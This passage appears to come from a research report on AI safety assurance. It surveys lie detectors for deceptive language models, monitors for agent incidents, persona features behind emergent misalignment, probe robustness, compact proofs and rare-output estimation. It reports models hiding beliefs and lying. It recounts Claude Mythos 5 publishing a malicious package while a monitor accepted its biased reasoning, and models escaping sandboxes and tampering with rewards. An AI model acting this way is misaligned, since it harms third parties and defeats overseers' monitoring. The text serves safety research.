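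Cooney and colleagues then compared lies a model tells on instruction with lies it learned in training. For instructed lies, they tested 31 models with a wide range of prompts, and detection tended to improve as models became more capable. For trained lies, they built 13 models that hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and deny it when asked. To check that these models were really lying, they kept only responses whose written reasoning clearly showed signs of the hidden belief.

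The detectors were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average. The table also gives AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
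| Probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The probe in the top row had an AUROC of 0.75, so it still ranked most lies above most honest answers, but its threshold was so badly placed that its classifications were almost useless. A misuse team could fix this by collecting recent labeled examples and moving the threshold. But a developer would have no such examples of lies that a model tells on its own initiative.

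The two probes also failed for different reasons. The probe in the top row was already at chance when the researchers instructed a model to hide the user's gender without training it to, so it had failed to transfer to a new style of lying. The "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the same instructed behavior and declined only on the trained version, so the model's training was the likely cause. A monitor for deployed models has to keep working when the style of lying and the model's training both change at once.

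Fine-tuning a whole model as a lie detector doesn't avoid the problem. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) drew lies from open models in 12 settings, trained detectors on half of the lie types and tested them on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking an untrained detector. Adding more varied lies to the training data did not help.

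In these tests, detectors transferred between lies that were superficially similar. A detector trained on models that denied being able to handle text drawings also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose, and in both cases the lie involved a claim of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on roleplay. The misuse probes that learned the phrasing of harmful requests had a similar problem, but a misuse team has a better chance of collecting counterexamples.

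### Whether the staged lies are lies

These low scores might also understate what the detectors can do, because the labels could be wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to create a false belief to achieve something. They identify three obstacles.

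A model can mislead people without trying to make them believe anything. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a response to the name. To tell whether a model is trying to deceive, researchers have to vary what the audience knows and see whether the model adjusts its answers.

A model may also be playing a role. In one honesty test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a thriller scene describing the agent's rigid posture and rush of adrenaline. When researchers asked it who would likely write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The test labels the agent's reply a lie, even though the model may have been writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone.

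Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Researchers often determine a model's belief in a neutral conversation and count a contradiction elsewhere as a lie. Gemini's instructions in one case said that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning, and the researchers suspect that it had in some sense accepted the claim. If so, a detector that labeled its answer honest would be right, but the benchmark would count that label as an error.

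Checks of existing datasets suggest that labeling errors occur in practice. Hopkins and colleagues changed about 25% of their labels after a second review. Cooney and colleagues had a model review one part of *Liars' Bench*, and its judgments differed from 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" ones. The reviewing model can also be wrong, but if a third of the responses labeled as lies were honest mistakes, a perfect lie detector would appear to miss a third of the lies.

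Taking labels from the chain of thought helps only in part. If researchers count a case as deception only when the model writes out its intention, they test detectors only on deception that anyone could read in the transcript. Smith and colleagues want detectors that also work when the model does not write out its intention. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a related circularity in their own models, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it said already requires a way to detect lies.

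EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* on a lie-detection contest reports that the lies mostly concerned facts a judge could check without understanding the model's goals. A misleading summary of mixed evidence would be much harder to label, and research agents will have many chances to write one.

A developer could reply that a monitor only has to raise suspicion, not establish what a model believes, so a signal that merely accompanies misbehavior could be enough. Cooney and colleagues call this the weak hope for lie detectors and think it is still plausible. They consider the strong hope, that detectors could support confident claims about a model's beliefs, far out of reach.

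The value of a weak signal depends on where the developer uses it. Suppose a detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and flags 1% of honest cases, which means it catches 31% of lies. Applied to 10 million conversations with 100 serious deceptions, it would flag 31 of the deceptions and about 100,000 honest conversations. Applied to 10,000 high-risk agent runs, also with 100 deceptions, it would flag 31 of the deceptions and 99 honest runs, so almost a quarter of its flags would be correct. Both calculations assume that the rates from staged lies carry over to real ones, which nobody has been able to test.

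### Monitors and the 2026 incidents

In Cooney and colleagues' study, the best detector of trained lies was a language model that read the whole transcript, including the chain of thought, and did not use activations. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected the lying models for beliefs that appeared in their written reasoning. On instructed lies, the same detector scored at least 0.95 for ten of the eleven most capable models, none of which was told to keep its lying out of its reasoning.

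This may not last. Lindsey warned in a December 2026 update that more reasoning may take place internally as models improve. Training can also teach a model to write acceptable reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that some training runs had accidentally used the chain of thought. The company tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide how it actually reasons.

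The Claude incidents during security tests exposed a different weakness when Anthropic later ran several monitors on the transcripts. New monitors that read the chain of thought after a run has ended would have caught the other incidents but missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The model had reasoned at length that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor relied on that reasoning when it concluded that nobody was being harmed. The reasoning was fully visible but biased, so the monitor's conclusion was biased too.

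Other monitors did better. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the behavior. The classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against misuse in cybersecurity would have blocked all three main incidents, and those that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. Detecting a cyberattack doesn't require knowing what the model believes about its surroundings, which may be why classifiers built to catch misuse also worked on a case of misalignment.

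These results cover incidents that had already happened, and Anthropic built the live monitors in response to them. They include a detection rate for a handful of known runs but no matching false-alarm rate, so they offer limited evidence about future incidents.

Better monitors would not have been enough, because the tests ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. It has since deployed a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, stops the action, ends the task and alerts a person. False alarms can also lead reviewers to dismiss correct flags. According to the same disclosure, when automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, people sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

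Monitors that read a model's internal states could in principle catch what its written reasoning leaves out. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* argues that black-box monitoring has structural limits and that methods using a model's representations are more promising. According to Lindsey's update, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

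In the Mythos 5 transcript, the natural language autoencoder's text contradicted the model's claim of a simulation at dozens of actions, so an alarm that needed only one such reading would have gone off many times during the run. It might also go off during harmless runs, since every action is another chance for a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per action and independent errors, about 63% of harmless 1,000-action runs would set off at least one alarm. Before relying on this signal, a developer would need to know how often it appears in transcripts of long, unusual but harmless runs, which are easier to collect than examples of real deception.

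## Predicting what training will do to a model

Suppose a company plans to train its chatbot on 6,000 new answers about car repair and wants to know what else the training will change. It can study the current chatbot on any input, but the trained model doesn't exist yet. That model will have different weights, and customers will ask it questions that nobody has tried on either version. A distribution-bound claim, however accurate, covers only new inputs to the same model. The company needs a finding that holds for the changed model on new inputs.

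When predicting the effects of training, the closest equivalent to the inputs studied is a set of past training runs. If a feature rose in ten runs that went wrong and stayed flat in ten that didn't, a developer can use it to judge an eleventh run of the same kind. The reliability of that judgment depends on how closely the new run resembles the old ones in its data, training method and starting model.

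Developers can train the model and look at the result instead of predicting it. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks with no mention of a reviewer. A prediction from the model's internals is useful if it comes before such signs appear, costs less than the training run, or reveals something that behavioral tests miss.

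### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a small dataset of incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model's list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

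Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning models on code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when they used secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational. A developer therefore can't predict the outcome from the code alone. The size of the effect also depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found 20% of sampled answers misaligned on eight selected questions, but 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance.

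### The persona features behind it

The OpenAI researchers, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the internal change that turned bad car advice into bank robbery. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They then ran the model on 44 prompts that might bring out misalignment, before and after fine-tuning, and computed for each feature

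shift = average strength after fine-tuning − average strength before

The researchers took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most and steered the original model with each one. Ten of them controlled misalignment especially strongly while leaving the model's answers coherent.

The most effective feature responded to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

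This suggests how fine-tuning on bad car advice can change a model's answers on other subjects. GPT-4o may have learned many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes the model more likely to give bad car advice, which the fine-tuning rewards, but it also changes the model's answers about banks.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to four other models, all of them open and drawn from three families, and found similar features. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. How far a feature had shifted did not predict how strongly it affected behavior when steered, so a developer who watched only the features that shifted most could miss those with the strongest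 effects.

Vetter and colleagues also tried to use features to predict which data would cause emergent misalignment. They searched a million web documents for the human-written texts that most activated the harmful features, and fine-tuned models on them. These texts did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, although question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content did change the models' behavior. Knowing which features control misalignment was therefore not enough to predict which data would cause it.

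*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning, besides shifting a model toward a bad character, also damages its ability to simulate different characters. A developer who measured only movement toward one persona would miss that damage.

### Whether the features gave a warning

Wang and colleagues trained separate models on different mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. Misalignment showed up in their tests once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5% bad data, when the models still scored 0% for misalignment.

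The feature is evidence about the data more than about the model. It indicated what training on a larger share of the bad data would do. The models trained on 5% bad data had finished training, and there is no evidence that they would have misbehaved later. A company can use the feature to check a dataset for contamination, but it first has to train a model on the data.

The feature also rose in a second case, further from the original examples, in which a model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but on other tests it was more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. The feature pointed to a problem that the main test had missed, although this is only one kind of training.

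In both cases, the researchers had chosen the features by comparing models with a known problem, so they knew what to look for. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, and somebody reading the list might have noticed them. Working out which of the 100 mattered still required a test that brought out the bad behavior. Wang and colleagues call their study a relatively straightforward auditing scenario because the problem was known and easy to reproduce, and the fine-tuning was brief.

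### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a trait the developer names in advance, such as evil or sycophancy. The method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 textbook).

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the steps. Researchers write instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, and have the model answer the same questions under both. In their own version, 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction gave 100 answers for each side. A second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fail either test. They then average the activations over the words of each remaining answer, at one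 layer, and subtract:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

To score training data, developers measure how far an activation h lies along this vector, which is its projection:

projection = (h · v) / ‖v‖

A dataset's score is the average projection of its answers minus the average projection of the model's own answers to the same prompts. A high score suggests that training on the dataset will push the model toward the trait. Developers can compute the score before training, so it is closer to a forecast than OpenAI's feature is.

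Chen and colleagues developed their method on instruction-tuned chat models. Its score depends only on the data and the starting model, so the forecast is the same however the developer trains. That is a problem if the outcome depends on the training method, as Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed, led to 3.4% misaligned answers. Training all the weights led to 0.3%, and the model's activations moved away from the misaligned persona instead of toward it. But training all the weights on bad medical advice made more than 20% of answers misaligned, so that method is not safe in general.

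Drake and Eberstadt propose a different predictor, which measures how much the persona helps a model fit the training data. It correctly ranked four datasets by the misalignment they caused. A random ranking would be right one time in 24, so this is suggestive evidence. They also made the measurement on models that had already been through the training.

Attempts to block the persona show how hard it is to predict the effect of a small change in training. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. Nadaf removed a set of persona directions from the activations during training, and misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. The interventions differ in that steering subtracts a vector, which pushes the activations away from the persona, and training may compensate by moving the weights toward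 it. Nadaf's model also failed to learn the narrow behavior it was trained on, so the intervention may have kept it from learning anything from the data.

### Forecasts that predict the wrong thing

Nadaf made an unusually early forecast, from the first step of training. The study used prompts unrelated to the training data, each paired with one misaligned and one aligned answer, and defined

margin = log-probability of the misaligned answer − log-probability of the aligned one

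Nadaf used the first weight update to estimate how the margin would move on each prompt, then continued training for 375 steps. The estimates correlated with the actual movement at 0.77 to 0.80.

The forecast mostly identified the prompts on which the margin moves easily, though a developer might mistake that for a successful prediction of misalignment. A first training step on harmless chat pushed the models toward misaligned answers more than a first step on insecure code did. When the models wrote their own answers, those trained on insecure code gave misaligned ones 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, which is if anything the reverse of the expected order.

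*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an even closer fit for reinforcement learning. It estimates changes in a feature with the Price equation, which biologists use to split a change in a population's average trait into the parts due to selection and transmission. The estimates had a correlation of 0.9993 with the measured changes between checkpoints. This method works well for explaining a change as it happens, but a developer deciding whether to start a run needs to know how the finished model will behave.

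*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) aims to predict, before fine-tuning begins, which SAE features will shift. In its experiments, training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics mainly affected a small subset of features. The paper studies how a skill carries over to other domains, so its results don't show whether the same approach would predict a harmful side effect.

### Watching for the change during training

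Developers may not need to predict a change if they can detect it during training. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extended the idea of a persona vector to seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy. Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved along each trait's direction. A small statistical model fitted to earlier runs then predicted the rate of misalignment from the seven measurements.

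They tested the seven-trait monitor on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets they had not used for fitting. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, defined as those where more than 6% of answers were misaligned, and falsely flagged 2.0% of the others. A single "evil" persona vector missed 3.7% and falsely flagged 25.5%. Nearly half of the checkpoints in the test were dangerous. If only 10 in 1,000 were, both monitors would still catch nearly all of them, but the seven-trait monitor would raise about 20 false alarms and the persona vector about 250.

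The monitor rarely gave advance warning. In 24 runs that became misaligned, it flagged the problem before the behavior crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. It takes little compute, so it can be used to decide when to run a full behavioral test.

Its accuracy also depended on how closely a new run resembled the old ones:

| Change since the monitor was fitted | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
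|---|---|
| New datasets only | 1.8% |
| Training all the weights instead of using LoRA | About 22% |
| A new model, Qwen2.5 14B | 100% |
| The same new model, after refitting | 16.4% |

Another new model, Phi-4, gave good results without refitting, so a developer can't tell in advance which models will need refitting. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and refitting did not solve this. The monitor also needed examples of training that had gone wrong. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers left out all the datasets of harmful advice, and 68% when they also left out a dataset that encouraged dangerous sports.

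### Side effects beyond misalignment

Most training isn't meant to teach anything bad, but it can still have harmful side effects. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models to show each of 24 traits and measured what happened to the other 23. Fine-tuning the models to cooperate made them more likely to comply with harmful requests, and fine-tuning them to claim sentience increased their tendency toward self-preservation.

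They compared several ways to predict these side effects. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's predictions and the measured effects of fine-tuning, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the model to show the trait, without training it | 0.58 |
| The average side effect of fine-tuning for other traits | 0.58 |
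| A forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |

None of these methods uses activations, so they are a baseline that a method based on internals should beat. The best of them is to look at what the same training did to other models. Similarly, training settings were the better predictor for the parenthesis models, as long as the settings were familiar.

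The training method also mattered. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach the same traits, the side effects had a correlation of only 0.42 with those of fine-tuning. Hunter and colleagues conclude that generalization remains hard to predict and recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning.

### Whether old findings work on the new model

We can use an old finding to predict how a model will behave after training only if the finding still holds. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the widest test of this for probes. Duan trained probes for four properties, such as harmfulness and private information, on two models with roughly 2 and 7 billion parameters, then updated the models in 12 ways and ran the unchanged probes on them.

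Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did almost no damage to the probes. Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven unusable. Probes for private information lost at least this much in 57% of all cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them.

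New probes trained on the updated models recovered about 98% of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal rather than removed it. Duan could also repair the old probes without labels, by running the old and new models on the same prompts and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, where a repaired probe had to recover at least half the loss or reach an AUROC above 0.70. Probes for harmfulness and private information returned to about their original level.

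Duan also predicted which probes would fail before testing them on the updated model. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual damage for kinds of update left out of the fitting, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. This advantage nearly disappeared for a model left out of the fitting, where the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64.

Repairs to probes may not transfer between models either. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC, on a scale of 100, after light training on refusals. One alternative design held up better than ordinary probes on that model but worse on the 7-billion-parameter version.

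Steering vectors seem to last longer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from OLMo-3-7B after 0.22% of its initial training, and the vectors still steered the finished chat model. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the later ones, so a direction can change a lot and still keep some of its effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that vectors that improve mathematical reasoning usually kept part of their benefit when moved between versions of a model. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), a vector taken from a related fine-tuned model worked where the usual extraction had failed.

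A developer trying to predict the side effects of training wants to know whether training has moved the model along a given direction. Successfully steering the new model with a vector for that direction shows only that adding the vector still affects behavior.

SAE features are harder to reuse after a model is updated. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model on four tasks while keeping the SAEs fixed, then used them to identify specific features that the fine-tuning had disrupted. Training a new SAE doesn't reliably recover the old features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data from different random starting points, and in one case only 30% of the features matched. A developer who retrains an SAE after each update would have to identify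 and test many of the important features again.

The work needed to start over therefore varies widely. A new persona vector takes a few hundred scored answers, and repairing a probe takes unlabeled prompts and access to both versions of the model. Refitting Nghiem and colleagues' monitor as they first built it takes 12 training runs per model, with behavioral tests at 156 checkpoints.

### Predictions or a familiar family of cases

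The evidence so far supports prediction in cases similar to those already studied. Most of the successful tests used bad advice or insecure code written by language models, short fine-tuning runs, and questions that Betley and colleagues had introduced. The findings also apply to new runs of this kind, since Nghiem and colleagues' monitor worked on new datasets and OpenAI's feature became more active in a model that had learned to cheat. But changes to the training method, the model or the style of the text have each led to failures.

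The training that most concerns developers is even further from the cases studied. To learn what flawed reinforcement learning does to a large model, Anthropic trained one on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic found this by running the training and testing the model's behavior.

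Such an experiment could also test whether internals predict anything new. Before training, researchers would divide such environments into several sets, add some harmless ones, and fix their features, vectors and thresholds using only the starting model. They would then publish a forecast for each set of which harmful behaviors will increase and by how much. They should include some sets twice, with different training methods, because a score based only on the data can't predict both outcomes correctly if they differ. The researchers would check the forecasts against the trained models' behavior and compare their accuracy with that of forecasts made by running the same training on a smaller model. If the forecasts from internals were no more accurate, the developer would learn more by training the smaller model first.

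## Formal guarantees about behavior

A formal guarantee is a proved claim about what a model does on every input in a stated domain, or about how often it does something over a stated probability distribution. For example, a developer might prove a worst-case claim, such as that a speed controller never outputs more than 30, whatever its sensors report. The developer might instead prove that the output exceeds 30 on at most one in a million readings from a given distribution. This second claim covers only that distribution, but it rests on a proof rather than on a sample of readings.

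A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. It can include proofs, but it can also rest on tests, experience with similar systems or the system's limited capabilities. For example, Anthropic argues without any proofs that severe misalignment in its models is very unlikely.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver, and concludes that the car probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions. This is a little generous, since the 95% upper bound, calculated the same way as for clean audit runs, is about three failures per million miles. The bigger problem is that conditions change. If other drivers get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, the figure may no longer apply.

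Guarantees and safety cases also differ in the assumptions they allow. Suppose two detectors each miss one dangerous action in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same action only once in 10,000. A safety case can include an argument that the misses are close enough to independent, while a guarantee needs either a proof of this or an explicit condition that it holds.

### Proving that a small model finds the largest number

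Many proofs about neural networks cover only small changes around one input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used interpretability to keep proofs of a model's accuracy over all its inputs short. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs.

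The simplest proof is to run the model on every input and count the correct answers. This is exact and requires no understanding of the model, but each extra number in the input multiplies the computation by at least 64.

To find something shorter, the researchers studied the weights of one model. They found that its attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.44. On the input 5, 9, 12, 10, about 90% of the attention therefore goes to 12, 8% to 10, 2% to 9 and almost none to 5, so the model answers 12.

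The first shortcut follows mostly from the architecture. The proof checks only inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Suppose the largest is 12 and the last is 10. If the model answers correctly when the remaining places are all 5s and when they are all 9s, it also answers correctly with one of each, because a mixture can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two does. This leaves about 87,000 combinations to check instead of 16.8 million inputs. The proof also assumes the least favorable order of the numbers, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because the researchers had found that order hardly matters to these models.

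The shortest proofs use more of what the researchers learned. The attention a number receives depends mainly on its size and very little on which number comes last. A proof can therefore group all numbers well below the largest and assume that the input contains whichever of them would hurt the model's performance most.

The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy | Inputs without a proof of correctness |
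|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.92% | 13,000 |
| Check the largest, the last and one other number | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% | 787,000 |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 5 million |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is 4.6 percentage points lower. The third takes only 16 times less computation than the second, and its guarantee is 25 points lower. The models' actual accuracy is the same in every row. The second proof doesn't establish that the model is correct on 787,000 of the inputs, but a typical model gets all but about 13,000 of those right.

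Each proof combines a general argument, which holds for any model with this architecture, and a calculation on one model's weights. The researchers could therefore apply strategies worked out on one model to the other 150 and get a valid bound for each. If their description fitted a model badly, the bound for that model would be low but still true. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter for models that matched the description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by other methods.

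Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A compact proof avoids that failure because gaps in understanding weaken the guarantee instead of making it false, which is unusual among the uses of interpretability.

### How small errors add up

Weak guarantees are a serious problem because a proof has to cover the worst case for everything it doesn't explain. When Gross and colleagues ablated the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy moved from 99.92% to 99.93%. The part looks irrelevant, but a proof still has to allow for the most it could reduce accuracy.

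Suppose a model's answer contains 100 small errors, each adding or subtracting 0.01. If they are independent, they mostly cancel and typically total about 0.1. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and total 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the model is almost certainly right, but a proof fails if it can't rule out the worst case.

Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified the attention calculation, which multiplies several matrices. Replacing the whole product with a simple pattern left a small error. When they simplified each matrix separately, the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. When they handled errors crudely in another part of the model, they could prove an accuracy of only 0.00034%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

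Understanding the model can prevent some of this. Suppose two parts of a model add 10 and −8 to the right answer's lead on one group of inputs, and −7 and 10 on another. The lead is 2 or 3, so the model is always right. A proof that takes the worst value of each part separately gets −7 − 8 = −15. Researchers who know that the second part depends almost entirely on the group can avoid this error by combining the two parts before taking the worst case. A method of this kind raised the accuracy proved by the third proof in the table from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

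Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, better interpretability would not be enough to produce short, tight proofs for large models. They suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and relying on heuristic arguments about the typical case.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, takes that route. Its researchers try to estimate how often a model produces some output, even if the output is too rare to show up in tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the task for a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a property C that an output either has or lacks:

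P = probability that M(x) has property C, for an input x drawn from D

With n random samples, the estimate of an output's probability is almost always zero if the true probability is far below 1/n. Sampling then can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. The difference matters if people will use the model billions of times, or if attackers can make the rare inputs common. Wu and Hilton also suggest that auditors could choose a distribution broad enough to include every input the model might receive after release, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. Auditors then wouldn't have to guess what triggers a hidden goal.

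The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of unrelated tokens from eight sources, such as Python code or Spanish text, and the property was that a particular token was the model's top prediction. The true probabilities, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, were measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times per source. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs.

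Importance sampling oversamples inputs that are likely to produce the output, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose a search finds a family of inputs on which the model gives the output 10% of the time, and the method samples these inputs a million times more often than they occur under D. The estimated probability of the output is then 0.1 / 1,000,000, or one in 10 million.

Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find an input that makes the model produce the target token. The better of its two versions splits the activation just before the output into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It then combines the first part from each run with the second part from every run, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The method counts how many of these would produce the target token.

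Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. However, like any search for bad inputs, importance sampling may fail to find one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a standard way of scrambling data. We can estimate the probability of a chosen hash by treating the output as random, even though it isn't feasible to find an input that produces it.

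These are estimates, so they can be wrong in ways a proof can't. The two parts of an activation may be uncorrelated without being independent, and the method does not bound the resulting error.

### Progress in 2026

Wu and Hilton also helped the methods by adjusting their raw estimates before scoring, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. They did this partly because their score is undefined for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that developers wouldn't have the true probabilities, and propose a score that doesn't need the adjustment. They found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs, while activation extrapolation tends to overestimate. For a safety team, a false zero is usually the worse error because it suggests there is no risk.

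The paper's own method breaks a rare event into steps. If a tenth of activations pass one threshold, a tenth of those pass the next, and so on for six steps, the event's probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, but each step only requires estimating a one-in-ten probability. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method draws activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, so its accuracy depends on how well that distribution fits.

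ARC has meanwhile moved to simpler networks to avoid sampling altogether. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks made only of MLP layers, with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their method starts from the distribution of inputs and uses the weights to calculate, without running the network on any input, the average activations at each layer, how activations vary together, and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve.

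With the same amount of computation, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for networks with four. The advantage was larger for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. With eight hidden layers, however, the most detailed versions were less accurate than sampling at the widths tested.

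The method isn't yet useful for safety because it relies on the weights being random, and training creates patterns in the weights that the method doesn't track. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would update the estimate as training changes the weights. ARC has ideas for this step but no working method.

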